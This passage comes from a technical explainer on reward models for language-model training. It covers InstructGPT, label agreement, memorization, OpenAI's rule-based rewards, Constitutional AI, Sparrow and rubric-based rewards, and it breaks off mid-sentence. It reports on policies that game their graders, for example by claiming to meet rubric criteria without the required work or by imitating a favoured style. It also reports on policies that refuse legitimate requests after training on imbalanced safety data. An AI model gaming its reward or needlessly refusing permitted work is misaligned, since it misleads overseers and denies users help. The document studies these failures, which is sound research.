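Here θ stands for the network's weights, *D* for the dataset of comparisons, and the fraction in front divides by the number of pairs. Training now scores each response once, calculates the loss for every pair from those scores, and makes one update. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The method also takes less computation, since nine responses need nine passes through the network, while 36 separate pairs would need 72. A batch of 64 prompts could hold up to 2,304 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out data improved greatly.

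Even with this change, Ouyang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, or full pass through the data, because more epochs quickly worsened the validation loss. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 percent gave similar results.

Reward models can still overfit when trained on larger datasets. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports that a second epoch caused a "catastrophic collapse" in its reward model's performance, which it attributes to memorization. Cohere trained the model for a single epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled, then used smaller batches and a lower learning rate in a second stage.

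Cohere also trained on *soft labels*, which express a preference as a probability instead of a binary choice. With an ordinary label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores widens, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With a soft label of 75 percent, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1 and rises beyond it.

### How accurate a reward model can be

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward model had learned only the preferences of particular labelers. They divided the labelers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating the held-out group and using three random seeds. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4 percent of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6 percent. (An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) The small drop suggests that most of what the models learned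 was common to all the labelers, though OpenAI had recruited and instructed them all in the same way.

The labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. That rate alone doesn't establish whether a reward model with 72.4 percent accuracy had reached its limit.

For any pair of responses, let *q* be the share of labelers who would choose the more popular one. The best possible predictor always names that response, so it matches a random labeler with probability *q*. Two random labelers agree if both choose the popular response or both choose the other:

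$$\text{agreement} = q^2 + (1 - q)^2$$

If every pair is equally difficult, an agreement rate of 72.6 percent means that *q*, and therefore the best possible accuracy, is 83.6 percent. If labelers are instead unanimous on 45 percent of pairs and split evenly on the other 55 percent, agreement and the best possible accuracy are both about 72.6 percent. Any other mixture of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate gives a ceiling between these two. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have been anywhere from at its ceiling to 11 percentage points below it. Finding out would require several labels for each comparison, and OpenAI had just one for most of them. Even a few labels may not be enough. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which estimates such ceilings for labels of emotion in text, points out that a handful of annotations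 gives a biased estimate of how much people disagree.

The ceiling also depends on how developers collect the labels. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test for reward models that handle images, reports that rewriting the instructions to annotators raised the share of comparative judgments that did not conflict from 63 to 75 percent. Screening labelers seems to matter less than one might expect. To check its results, OpenAI hired a second set of labelers without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, more often than the screened labelers did.

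Annotators sometimes disagree for reasons other than error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the usual procedure: each person has a preference between the two responses, the labeling task captures it, and combining the labels of people who disagree recovers the true signal. The first assumption fails when an annotator has no preference and picks an answer because the task requires one. Clearer instructions may make such answers more uniform without making them more meaningful. The third assumption fails when people hold different values.

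A reward model can be trained to represent disagreement among annotators. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several annotations per comparison, turns the split of votes into soft labels, and trains the model to predict a mean score and a spread for each response. The model can then assign two responses the same mean but different uncertainty, which a standard reward model cannot do.

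### What the trained policies gained

Training with the reward model produced large gains. Labelers preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. The unscreened labelers, whose judgments had played no part in training, ranked the models similarly. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT models made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

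InstructGPT had also learned from demonstrations, so the reward model accounts for only part of this. Comparing InstructGPT with a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on demonstrations better measures what the later stages added. InstructGPT won 73.4 percent of those comparisons.

A reward model can greatly improve a policy even when it disagrees with labelers on more than a quarter of comparisons. Many of these disagreements are probably on pairs that people would also dispute, where choosing the "wrong" response does little harm. Random labeling errors also tend to average out, as a verifier's random errors do.

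However, consistent tendencies in the labels don't average out, and InstructGPT seems to have learned one. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the largest model answered that the result couldn't be predicted accurately and listed factors such as the size and density of the cannonball. Ouyang and colleagues had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They suspect that labelers therefore favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

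### What the InstructGPT paper says about stability

The InstructGPT paper contains very little evidence on whether reward-model quality affects the stability of reinforcement learning, although people sometimes cite it for this claim. The instability described in its main text occurred while training the 175-billion-parameter reward model. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that this model was less suitable as PPO's value function and used 6-billion-parameter reward models instead, which also saved a great deal of computation.

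According to an appendix, the larger reward models could potentially reach a lower validation loss, but their training was less stable. This matters because the value function starts as a copy of the reward model. The 6-billion-parameter models trained stably across a wide range of learning rates and, in preliminary experiments, "led to equally strong PPO models".

That remark is the closest the paper comes to varying the quality of the reward and measuring the effect on reinforcement learning, and it comes with no figures. Ouyang and colleagues trained every final InstructGPT policy, whatever its size, against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, and they report no policies trained against the reward models from the five-group experiment. The paper therefore does not show how much a better or worse reward model would have changed the outcome.

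The appendices describe instability in reinforcement learning itself. When the researchers trained the two smaller policies without mixing in ordinary text prediction, every run with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. The successful runs used the same reward model, so the size of the updates probably explains the divergence. Runs that included text prediction were less sensitive to the learning rate.

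NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that stable reinforcement learning depended heavily on how well the reward model generalized, and that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar outputs from the policy better. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often led to instability or collapse, because the reward model gave misleading scores. The developers therefore took their reinforcement learning prompts from the reward model's own dataset. They also left out mathematics and competitive programming, since an early run that included mathematics prompts scored 2 percent lower on the AIME 2025 competition.

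This is one team's experience with one training recipe, but it suggests why a small reward model may have been enough for InstructGPT. Nearly all of OpenAI's prompts came from the same group of customers, so its reward model scored responses to fewer unfamiliar requests.

### When the reward model becomes the value function

Starting the value function as a copy of the reward model has another weakness. A value function has to predict the final score from earlier tokens in a response, but the pairwise loss applies only to the score at the last token, so nothing in training makes the reward model's output at earlier tokens meaningful.

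Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested how well reward models judge incomplete responses by giving them only the first half of each response. Models with up to 8 billion parameters picked the better response about half the time, no better than guessing. In his PPO runs, a value function initialized from an ordinary reward model needed 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and during that time the policy could receive poor estimates of which outputs were better than average. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps to avoid this made the run clearly worse overall.

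Nikulkov's alternative is to train the score after *k* tokens to predict the score of the finished response:

$$r(x, y_{0..k}) = E\big[r(x, y) \mid x, y_{0..k}\big]$$

He adds two penalties to the pairwise loss. One grows with the squared difference between each early score and the final score, and the other with the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens. In the first penalty, training treats the final score as fixed, so early scores move toward it. Without this restriction, accuracy on complete responses fell faster as the penalty grew stronger.

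With a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on half-finished responses rose from 51.1 to 84.7 percent, while accuracy on complete responses stayed almost the same (92.6 and 92.5 percent). When a version of the model listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8, its score dropped sharply at that token.

Using one fixed network as both reward model and value function reduced peak memory by 27 percent and the time per step by 19 percent, but it did not improve the policies. When a variant added a small trainable component for the value function, a language-model judge preferred the policy trained with that variant on 33.7 percent of prompts and the ordinary policy on 34.3 percent. The early inaccuracy of an ordinary value function therefore seems to have done no lasting harm in these runs.

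### Larger and more carefully labelled datasets

InstructGPT relied on about 40 people, most of whom worked in English. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open NVIDIA dataset with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Three to five people judged each sample on a six-step scale, from one response being much better to the other being much better. Annotators needed a relevant degree or work experience to judge scientific and programming questions, and fluent speakers judged the samples in 13 languages other than English. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language models.

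The reported agreement between annotators is very high (a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89), partly because of how the researchers selected labels. For each sample, they kept the three annotations closest to each other and discarded the sample if those three differed by more than two points. The figure therefore measures agreement within the cleaned dataset and doesn't show that people rarely disagree about such responses.

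The labels also differed between the two companies that supplied annotators. One company's annotators mostly gave clear verdicts, while the other's often chose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, though the second company also judged older and perhaps easier prompts. Reward models trained on the data scored about 10 percentage points higher than earlier ones on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench.

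A different approach is to use a small number of human labels to guide a much larger number of automatic ones. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. The first stage of their procedure ran for eight rounds and produced about a million comparisons:

1. People checked a set of comparisons under a detailed protocol. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgment themselves.
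2. The researchers trained a reward model on comparisons that language models had labelled and tested it on the human-checked set.
3. They searched a pool of comparisons whose existing labels nobody had verified for ones similar to those that the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
4. Several language models relabelled these comparisons after seeing similar examples with human labels, and the next round began.

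In the second stage, the best reward model and another trained only on human-checked data filtered tens of millions of further comparisons without human help. Comparisons that the best reward model already predicted with high confidence went into the dataset without further checks. This saves a great deal of work, but an error that the reward model shares with the original labels will enter the dataset.

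The resulting reward models suggest that good data can make up for a large difference in size. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9 percent on seven benchmarks, almost the same as the 71.2 percent of the team's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter version averaged 79.3 percent but scored only 70.6 percent on the benchmark of real human preferences. This is close to the accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model, but comparing the two numbers doesn't show whether there has been progress, because the responses and the people judging them were different. The highest accuracy a model can reach on this benchmark may also be low.

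All of these models use the plain pairwise loss. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models derived from their earlier 27-billion-parameter model, and none with a modified loss matched the original's average. They limit this conclusion to that family of models.

The pairwise loss also works for reward models that write out their reasoning before judging. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same verdict, so the predicted preference has to be an average over all of them. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) derives an update for this case that uses sampled reasoning. As in the ordinary loss, part of the update is weighted by the probability the model currently gives to the wrong response, so the comparisons it gets wrong count most.

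### What reward models memorize

A larger dataset helps only if the reward model learns the right things from it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model 25 times, each time on a different subset of a preference dataset. Each comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. A comparison's memorization score is the average probability the model gave the human choice when the comparison was in its training data, minus the average when it wasn't. For example, averages of 0.95 and 0.60 would give a score of 0.35.

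Verhoeven and colleagues found that a reward model seemed to memorize obvious comparisons, though one might hope it would handle these through general rules and memorize the difficult or unusual ones instead. When people had strongly preferred one response, the model was very confident if it had trained on that comparison, but hardly more confident than usual if it had not. The researchers think the model lowers its loss by widening the score gap on comparisons it already gets right. The pattern appeared in both datasets. In one, the training objective used the strength of the preference, which could produce the pattern, but in the other the model never received that information directly.

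The reward models also learned shortcuts. In PRISM, a dataset with responses from 21 language models, the strongest influence on the reward model was which language model had written the response. The reward model had no access to the language models' names, so it must have relied on differences in style. It favoured the language models that people generally liked, and did much worse on unseen comparisons in which a usually popular model had lost. In the second dataset, the reward model memorized comparisons from a separately recruited group of users, although these users' topics and command of English were no different. On unseen comparisons, the reward models also relied too much on simple cues such as length and whether a response complied with the request.

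Most of these experiments used a 1-billion-parameter reward model, but a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The authorship shortcut is a particular concern for reinforcement learning. In an ordinary test set, recognizing a popular model's style helps the reward model pick the better response. During reinforcement learning, every response comes from the same policy, so this cue no longer separates good responses from bad, and the policy may gain reward by imitating the favoured style.

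Developers can try to remove such shortcuts by changing how much each training comparison counts. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts with a trained reward model and estimates how giving more weight to any one comparison would change the model's loss on each part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the content and style of responses. The researchers then use these estimates to calculate a weight for every comparison, aimed at a chosen change such as less reliance on surface cues, and retrain the model with those weights. The method needs no new human labels, but developers must first know which shortcut to look for and have a test that exposes it.

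## Turning written rules into a reward

Developers sometimes know exactly how a model should respond, especially when it should refuse a request. Human comparisons teach this indirectly. Annotators interpret the developers' rules and a reward model then learns the rules from their choices, and either step can distort them. In one OpenAI experiment, annotators ranking responses about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which doesn't help people in other countries.

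*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct method, which OpenAI tested on safety training. During reinforcement learning, a language model checks each response against the written policy, and the results become part of the reward.

### From a policy to yes-or-no questions

The method starts from two documents. A *content policy* sorts requests into categories, which in the paper's simplified example cover erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. A *behavior policy* then assigns one of three response types to each category. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, used when someone expresses a wish to harm themselves, also acknowledges their feelings and gently encourages them to seek help. The third type, compliance, applies to ordinary requests and to borderline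 ones, such as a request to classify a hateful text.

Mu and colleagues broke the policy into 21 *propositions*, statements about a response that are either true or false. They observed that language models are more accurate on narrow questions like these than when grading a response against the whole policy at once. One proposition is that the response contains a short apology, and another is that it criticizes the user's request or values. For each proposition, a grader model reads the conversation and a few worked examples, then answers yes or no. The reward uses the probability of a "yes" instead of the answer itself, which preserves the grader's uncertainty.

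Ranking rules determine which combinations of propositions are better. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, the ideal response apologizes, declines and does nothing else. A judgmental refusal ranks lower, and a response with disallowed content ranks last. The researchers grouped these combinations into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. They estimated the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant propositions and scaling the results to sum to one. The class and proposition probabilities together form the *features* of a response. There are 20 features for hard refusals, 23 for soft refusals and 18 for compliance.

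### Fitting the weights

The total reward adds a weighted sum of these features to the score of an ordinary reward model:

$$R_{\text{total}}(x, y) = r(x, y) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(x, y)$$

Here *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, φ<sub>i</sub> is the value of feature *i*, and *w*<sub>i</sub> is its weight.

To find the weights, the researchers needed responses whose correct ranking they already knew. For each of about 6,700 prompts, they instructed a model without safety training to write four responses with chosen traits. If the policy required a refusal, the set contained one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response that did what the user asked. Automated checks confirmed that each response had the intended traits, and the ranking followed from the rules, so nobody had to compare the responses by hand. The weights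 then minimize a *hinge loss*, averaged over all pairs in which *y*<sub>w</sub> ranks above *y*<sub>l</sub>:

$$\text{loss} = \max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(x, y_l) - R_{\text{total}}(x, y_w)\big)$$

Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss reaches zero once the better response scores at least 1 higher than the worse one. Because there are so few weights, fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The weights are specific to one reward model because they have to correct the errors in how it ranks responses.

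### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse. In this invented example, the weights are +2 for refusing, −1.5 for judgmental language and −3 for disallowed content. The middle columns give the grader's probabilities.

| Response | Reward model alone | Refuses | Judgmental | Disallowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
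| Judgmental refusal | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| Compliance | 2.0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.95 | −0.8 |

For the judgmental refusal, the total is 0.7 + 2 × 0.95 − 1.5 × 0.85 − 3 × 0.01 ≈ 1.3. The reward model alone ranks compliance first and the polite refusal last, and adding the rules reverses this order. The average hinge loss over the three pairs falls from 2.0 to zero.

The policy learns to refuse first and to refuse politely later. If it produces each response a third of the time, the mean total is about 0.9. The judgmental refusal then has an advantage of about 0.3, so training makes it more likely. Training begins to discourage judgmental refusals only when the mean rises above 1.3, which happens once compliance has become rare.

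A single grader error can make the judgmental refusal score higher than the polite one. If the grader gave the judgmental refusal a probability of only 0.10 for judgmental language, its total would be 2.42, compared with 2.385 for the polite refusal.

### How accurate the grader has to be

To tune the grader's instructions, the OpenAI researchers labelled every relevant proposition by hand for 518 responses. They ran the grader on these responses, reviewed its mistakes, revised the instructions and then repeated this. These labels were the only new human data the method needed, apart from the policy itself. The researchers used a model trained only for helpfulness as the grader because it identified disallowed content more precisely.

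The table compares graders of four sizes, the largest comparable to GPT-4. A ranking error means that a flawed response received a higher total reward than the ideal one.

| Grader | Training compute, relative to the largest | Mean accuracy on propositions | Ranking errors, hard refusals | Ranking errors, compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% | 5.2% | 32.7% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% | 0.9% | 17.3% |
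| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The accuracy figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same responses used to measure accuracy. Accuracy also varied between propositions. The largest grader was right 99.6 percent of the time about threatening language but only 82.9 percent about whether a response was complete and accurate, which can require knowing the answer.

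The smallest grader was less accurate than random guessing, yet it produced few ranking errors on requests that the model should refuse, probably because the fitted weights depend on differences between responses. A grader that outputs "yes" too often can still assign a higher probability of "yes" to the response that has the trait.

The smaller graders made most of their ranking errors on requests that the model should answer, and policies trained with them refused more legitimate requests than policies trained with larger graders. Safety stayed about the same. As grader size increased, refusal style got worse and then improved. Small graders mostly rewarded refusing, so the policy learned to refuse well. With medium graders, the policy refused less often but did not learn good style. Only the largest grader produced a policy that refused less often and had good refusal style.

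### What the rules changed

Mu and colleagues compared three large policies. One had only helpfulness training, another also learned from human-labelled safety data, and the third was trained with the rules. Members of the research team judged the responses without knowing which policy wrote them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Policy | Responses without disallowed content | Legitimate requests not refused | F1 |
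|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The gain over human safety data is well outside the margin of error. The gain over helpfulness training alone is only 1.3 points, which could be noise because the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The human evaluation was a weak test of safety because it included only 70 requests that called for a hard refusal.

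A larger automated test used 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The share of responses free of disallowed content was 69 percent for the helpfulness-only policy, 96 percent for the rule-based policy and 99.8 percent for the policy trained on human safety data. F1 gives harmful answers and needless refusals equal weight, so a developer who considers a harmful answer far worse could reasonably prefer the human data.

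The WildChat figures come from the same propositions that supplied the training reward, so they may share its errors. Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier, ranked the policies in the same order but found smaller gaps. The researchers averaged their results over five checkpoints late in training because scores after reinforcement learning vary widely. This smooths out fluctuations within a run but doesn't estimate how much results differ between seeds.

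In ablations on a medium-sized policy, 56 percent of hard refusals had the desired style after the policy was trained to imitate the ideal synthetic responses. Reinforcement learning with only the helpfulness reward model, which gave no credit for that style, then reduced the share to zero. When the rules were added to the reward, the share rose to 77 percent instead.

Fitting the weights had little effect on overall safety. Weights set by hand at equal intervals from −1 to 1 gave an F1 of 93.1, compared with 94.1 for fitted weights, a difference within the margin of error. But with the hand-set weights, only 3 percent of refusals had the right style. Multiplying those weights by ten raised this to 68 percent, probably because it gave the rules more influence relative to the reward model's score.

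*AutoRule* (2025) uses a simpler formula that adds the plain average of a set of yes-or-no checks to the reward model's score. That average is at most 1. In the worked example, the reward model scores compliance 1.5 higher than the polite refusal, so the average could not reverse their order unless the developers rescaled the scores.

### Rules that pass through training data

Glaese, McAleese and colleagues had earlier used written rules to train Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that can search the web (*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, 2022). They wrote 23 short rules, including one against making threats and one against claiming to have feelings or opinions. Human raters received one rule at a time, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it had. The researchers then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on these labels to estimate the probability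 that the chatbot had broken a given rule in a dialogue.

This *rule-conditioned reward model* does much the same job as OpenAI's grader, but it needed far more human work. According to Mu and colleagues, DeepMind collected more than 14,000 annotated conversations. Sparrow's reward also combined the scores differently, by averaging the scores for all the rules, rescaling this average and the preference score to comparable ranges, and adding them. This procedure doesn't check whether the total ranks responses correctly. A plain average also gives every rule the same weight, so the reward penalizes a threat no more than a claim to have an opinion.

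Glaese and colleagues provide separate evidence for asking narrow questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, raters' agreement was 0.53 when they judged whether a dialogue broke any of the specific rules about harm, and 0.37 when they judged the same dialogues against one general rule. Given one dialogue that broke a rule and one that did not, the rule-conditioned model gave the offending dialogue the higher score 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a general safety classifier trained on the same data.

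After training, Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8 percent of conversations in which people tried to make it do so. It did not improve on several rules, including those on stereotypes and medical advice, for which the researchers had collected less data. Many of the raters who supplied the general preferences had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly chosen responses that broke them.

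In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic used no human labels for harmlessness. They wrote 16 general principles, such as choosing the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. For each of 182,831 prompts, a language model compared two responses under a randomly chosen principle, and the researchers used its probabilities for the two options as a soft label. They trained an ordinary reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it for reinforcement learning.

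The principles therefore affect the policy only through the comparisons, so changing a principle requires new labels and a new reward model. Crowdworkers found the resulting models significantly more harmless than models trained on human labels, and the models almost never gave evasive answers.

When the language model reasoned before choosing, it usually assigned its choice a probability close to 1. Policies trained on these confident labels gave more extreme responses, so Bai and colleagues restricted the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent. This limits the best-fitting gap between two scores to about 0.4. Too much reinforcement learning still produced harsh replies or stock phrases, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, though the researchers judged this only by reading examples.

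Mu and colleagues object that such general principles leave the language model to decide what is harmful, and that turning detailed rules into comparisons can lose some of the detail. They did not train a policy with Constitutional AI as a baseline, so their evidence for the second objection comes from comparisons made by humans.

### Control and quick corrections

OpenAI's first policy trained on human safety data refused every request in the evaluation that it should have answered. Only a third of the legitimate requests in the reward model's data included a refusal among the ranked responses. As a result, the data contained three times as many examples of good refusals as of bad ones, and the reward model scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This imbalance ruined the run even though safety data made up only 1 percent of the reward model's training set. The researchers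 noticed the problem only after reinforcement learning had finished, and they had to insert refusals into the data by hand and train again.

A rule against needless refusals applies directly whenever the policy refuses needlessly. If the grader misses some cases, developers can revise its instructions, test them on the labelled responses and refit the weights. The correction then applies to every response, whereas human labels collected under faulty instructions may have to be discarded.

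Adding rules to an existing reward model can also improve the resulting policy. With the reward model trained on human safety data, adding rules raised the medium-sized policy's F1 from 85.7 to 93.9. With one trained on outdated safety data, F1 rose from 87.7 to 94.2. The researchers also reduced the human safety data to 518 responses, the same number they had labelled for the grader, and the resulting policy's F1 was only 81.5. Different people had labelled the two sets, so this is only a rough comparison of how efficiently each method uses human labelling.

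### What a list of rules can miss

The drawback of this control is that the reward covers only what the developers thought to write down. Glaese and colleagues tested this by asking people to draw out any kind of harmful behaviour from an early version of the chatbot. At least 19 of the 566 dialogues contained harms that none of the specific rules covered, all involving misinformation or dangerous information.

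A reward that scores responses one at a time can't penalize faults that only appear across many responses. For example, a chatbot can follow a rule against stereotypes in every answer and still rarely mention women when asked about notable scientists. On one test of gender stereotypes, where 0 means balanced answers and 1 means always reinforcing the stereotype, reinforcement learning raised a chatbot's score from 0.06 to 0.10.

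Mu and colleagues add that their method suits behaviour that developers can divide into explicit, easily judged propositions. A good essay is much harder to define this way. They suggest using rules for clear requirements, such as avoiding slang, and leaving overall coherence to a reward model trained on human preferences. They warn that replacing human feedback with a language model reduces human supervision and could magnify the model's biases.

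### Rubrics for individual prompts

The same safety propositions can serve thousands of requests, but an open question in medicine or science needs criteria of its own. A rubric can therefore be a weighted list written for one prompt, and the reward is the share of the available weight that the response earns:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

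Here *g*<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the grader finds that criterion *k* holds and 0 if it doesn't. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and a response earns credit for avoiding them. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for stating the maximum dose of a drug, 3 for naming a side effect and −2 for recommending a dangerous combination. A response that states the dose, omits the side effect and doesn't recommend the combination scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

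*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a check against a known answer is a rubric with a single criterion. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics can also help when an answer is checkable, because a right-or-wrong check ignores the quality of the reasoning.

A policy can mislead the grader on each item of a rubric separately. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a policy whose responses increasingly included claims to satisfy the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation that the prompt requested. After 600 training steps, all eight responses received full marks in 41.2 percent of prompt groups, so the rubric contributed nothing to the advantages in those groups.

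### Weak and strong graders

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measures how much the grader's quality matters. Researchers at Scale AI trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on prompts with rubrics, about 12,500 in medicine and 19,800 in science. For each subject, they did two training runs with identical settings except for the grader, using GPT-4o-mini as the weak grader and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses for evaluation only.

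At each checkpoint, the researchers identified criteria that the training grader had begun to credit since the previous checkpoint. They defined the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Run | Grader's agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
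| Medicine, strong grader | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. With the strong grader, the reward and the panel's score stayed close together. Overall, the weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one. Repeating the weak-grader medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters produced a similar rise of about 25 points, so the problem isn't limited to small policies.

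The exploitation rate covers only newly credited criteria, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole reward the policy gained by exploiting the grader. It also counts random errors, because a criterion that the grader rejects at one checkpoint and mistakenly credits at the next looks newly learned. The rate's rise during training is therefore better evidence of hacking than its level. The strong grader's flat rate could come from steady random mistakes as easily as from the policy exploiting the grader.

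On a separate set of responses labelled by experts, the weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The strong grader and the members of the panel scored about 80 in both. Although the weak and strong graders differed by only four to six points on these ordinary responses, the policy increasingly exploited the weak grader but not the strong one.

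The researchers classified 53,447 cases in which a grader gave credit incorrectly. In 36 percent, the grader accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. In 35 percent, it credited something the response only implied or left out. In the remaining 29 percent, it accepted a related idea or a broad match in topic instead of the specific claim. Both graders made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions, which suggests that the mistakes are general weaknesses of rubric grading and that a stronger model mainly makes fewer of them.

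Results on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, confirmed that the weak grader had harmed the policy. With that grader, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper's text gives a quarter, which doesn't match its table.) With the strong grader, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that level.

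### When the rubric itself is incomplete

The Scale AI researchers tested whether accurate grading was enough by comparing the medical policy trained with the strong grader against the model it had started from. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when judging without it.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Its responses became nearly three times as long. These changes raised the reward because about 90 percent of the rubrics' weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9 percent depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Facts that an answer should contain are easy to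 list, but it is nearly impossible to list every way the answer could be false, bloated or misleading.

It is less certain how much worse the policy became. When judging without the rubric, the models were instructed to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors. This standard is sensible but favours the original model's shorter answers. On HealthBench, the same training run had improved the policy considerably, although that benchmark also mostly rewards the presence of content. The number of incorrect claims grew with the length of the responses, but better rubric scores had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong. The researchers trained only one seed per setting and describe the link between the rubrics and the longer answers as a correlation.

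Replacing the weak grader with the strong one reduced the decline in overall quality, judged without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 points in science.

### Repairing graders and rubrics

*OPD Before RL* requires its grader to quote supporting text for each content criterion, so that a response cannot earn credit just by claiming to be correct. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives its grader worked examples for the item being scored, each with the correct grade and the reasoning behind it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety, found that explicit scoring guidelines brought a grader's scores significantly closer to those of human annotators.

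In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) add known biases to a grader. This lets researchers see when a policy starts to exploit a particular bias and how far it does so, which is difficult when a grader has several unknown biases at once.

Other methods change the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects and repairs them before reinforcement learning begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random selection of criteria at every training step. This may prevent the policy from relying on a few easily satisfied criteria, but it cannot add criteria that the rubric lacks. Combining a rubric with a general preference reward, as *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) proposes, could cover some of what the rubric omits. In its experiments on chat, science and medicine, its way of combining the two did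 better than either reward alone or a simple sum.

The relative weights of the parts of a rule-based reward can also affect training stability. In *SAVeR$^2$*, giving one part of the safety reward four times the weight of the others made training noticeably unstable and lowered the final scores.

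## Feeding the reward into the training loop

Before a raw score changes the policy, the training program may shift and rescale it, subtract a penalty, compare it with an average, and limit the size of the resulting update. Most of these operations are meant to prevent a particular instability, but some can cause a different one, especially when the differences between scores are no larger than the errors in them.

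### InstructGPT's full objective

Ouyang and colleagues trained the InstructGPT policies to maximize the following quantity:

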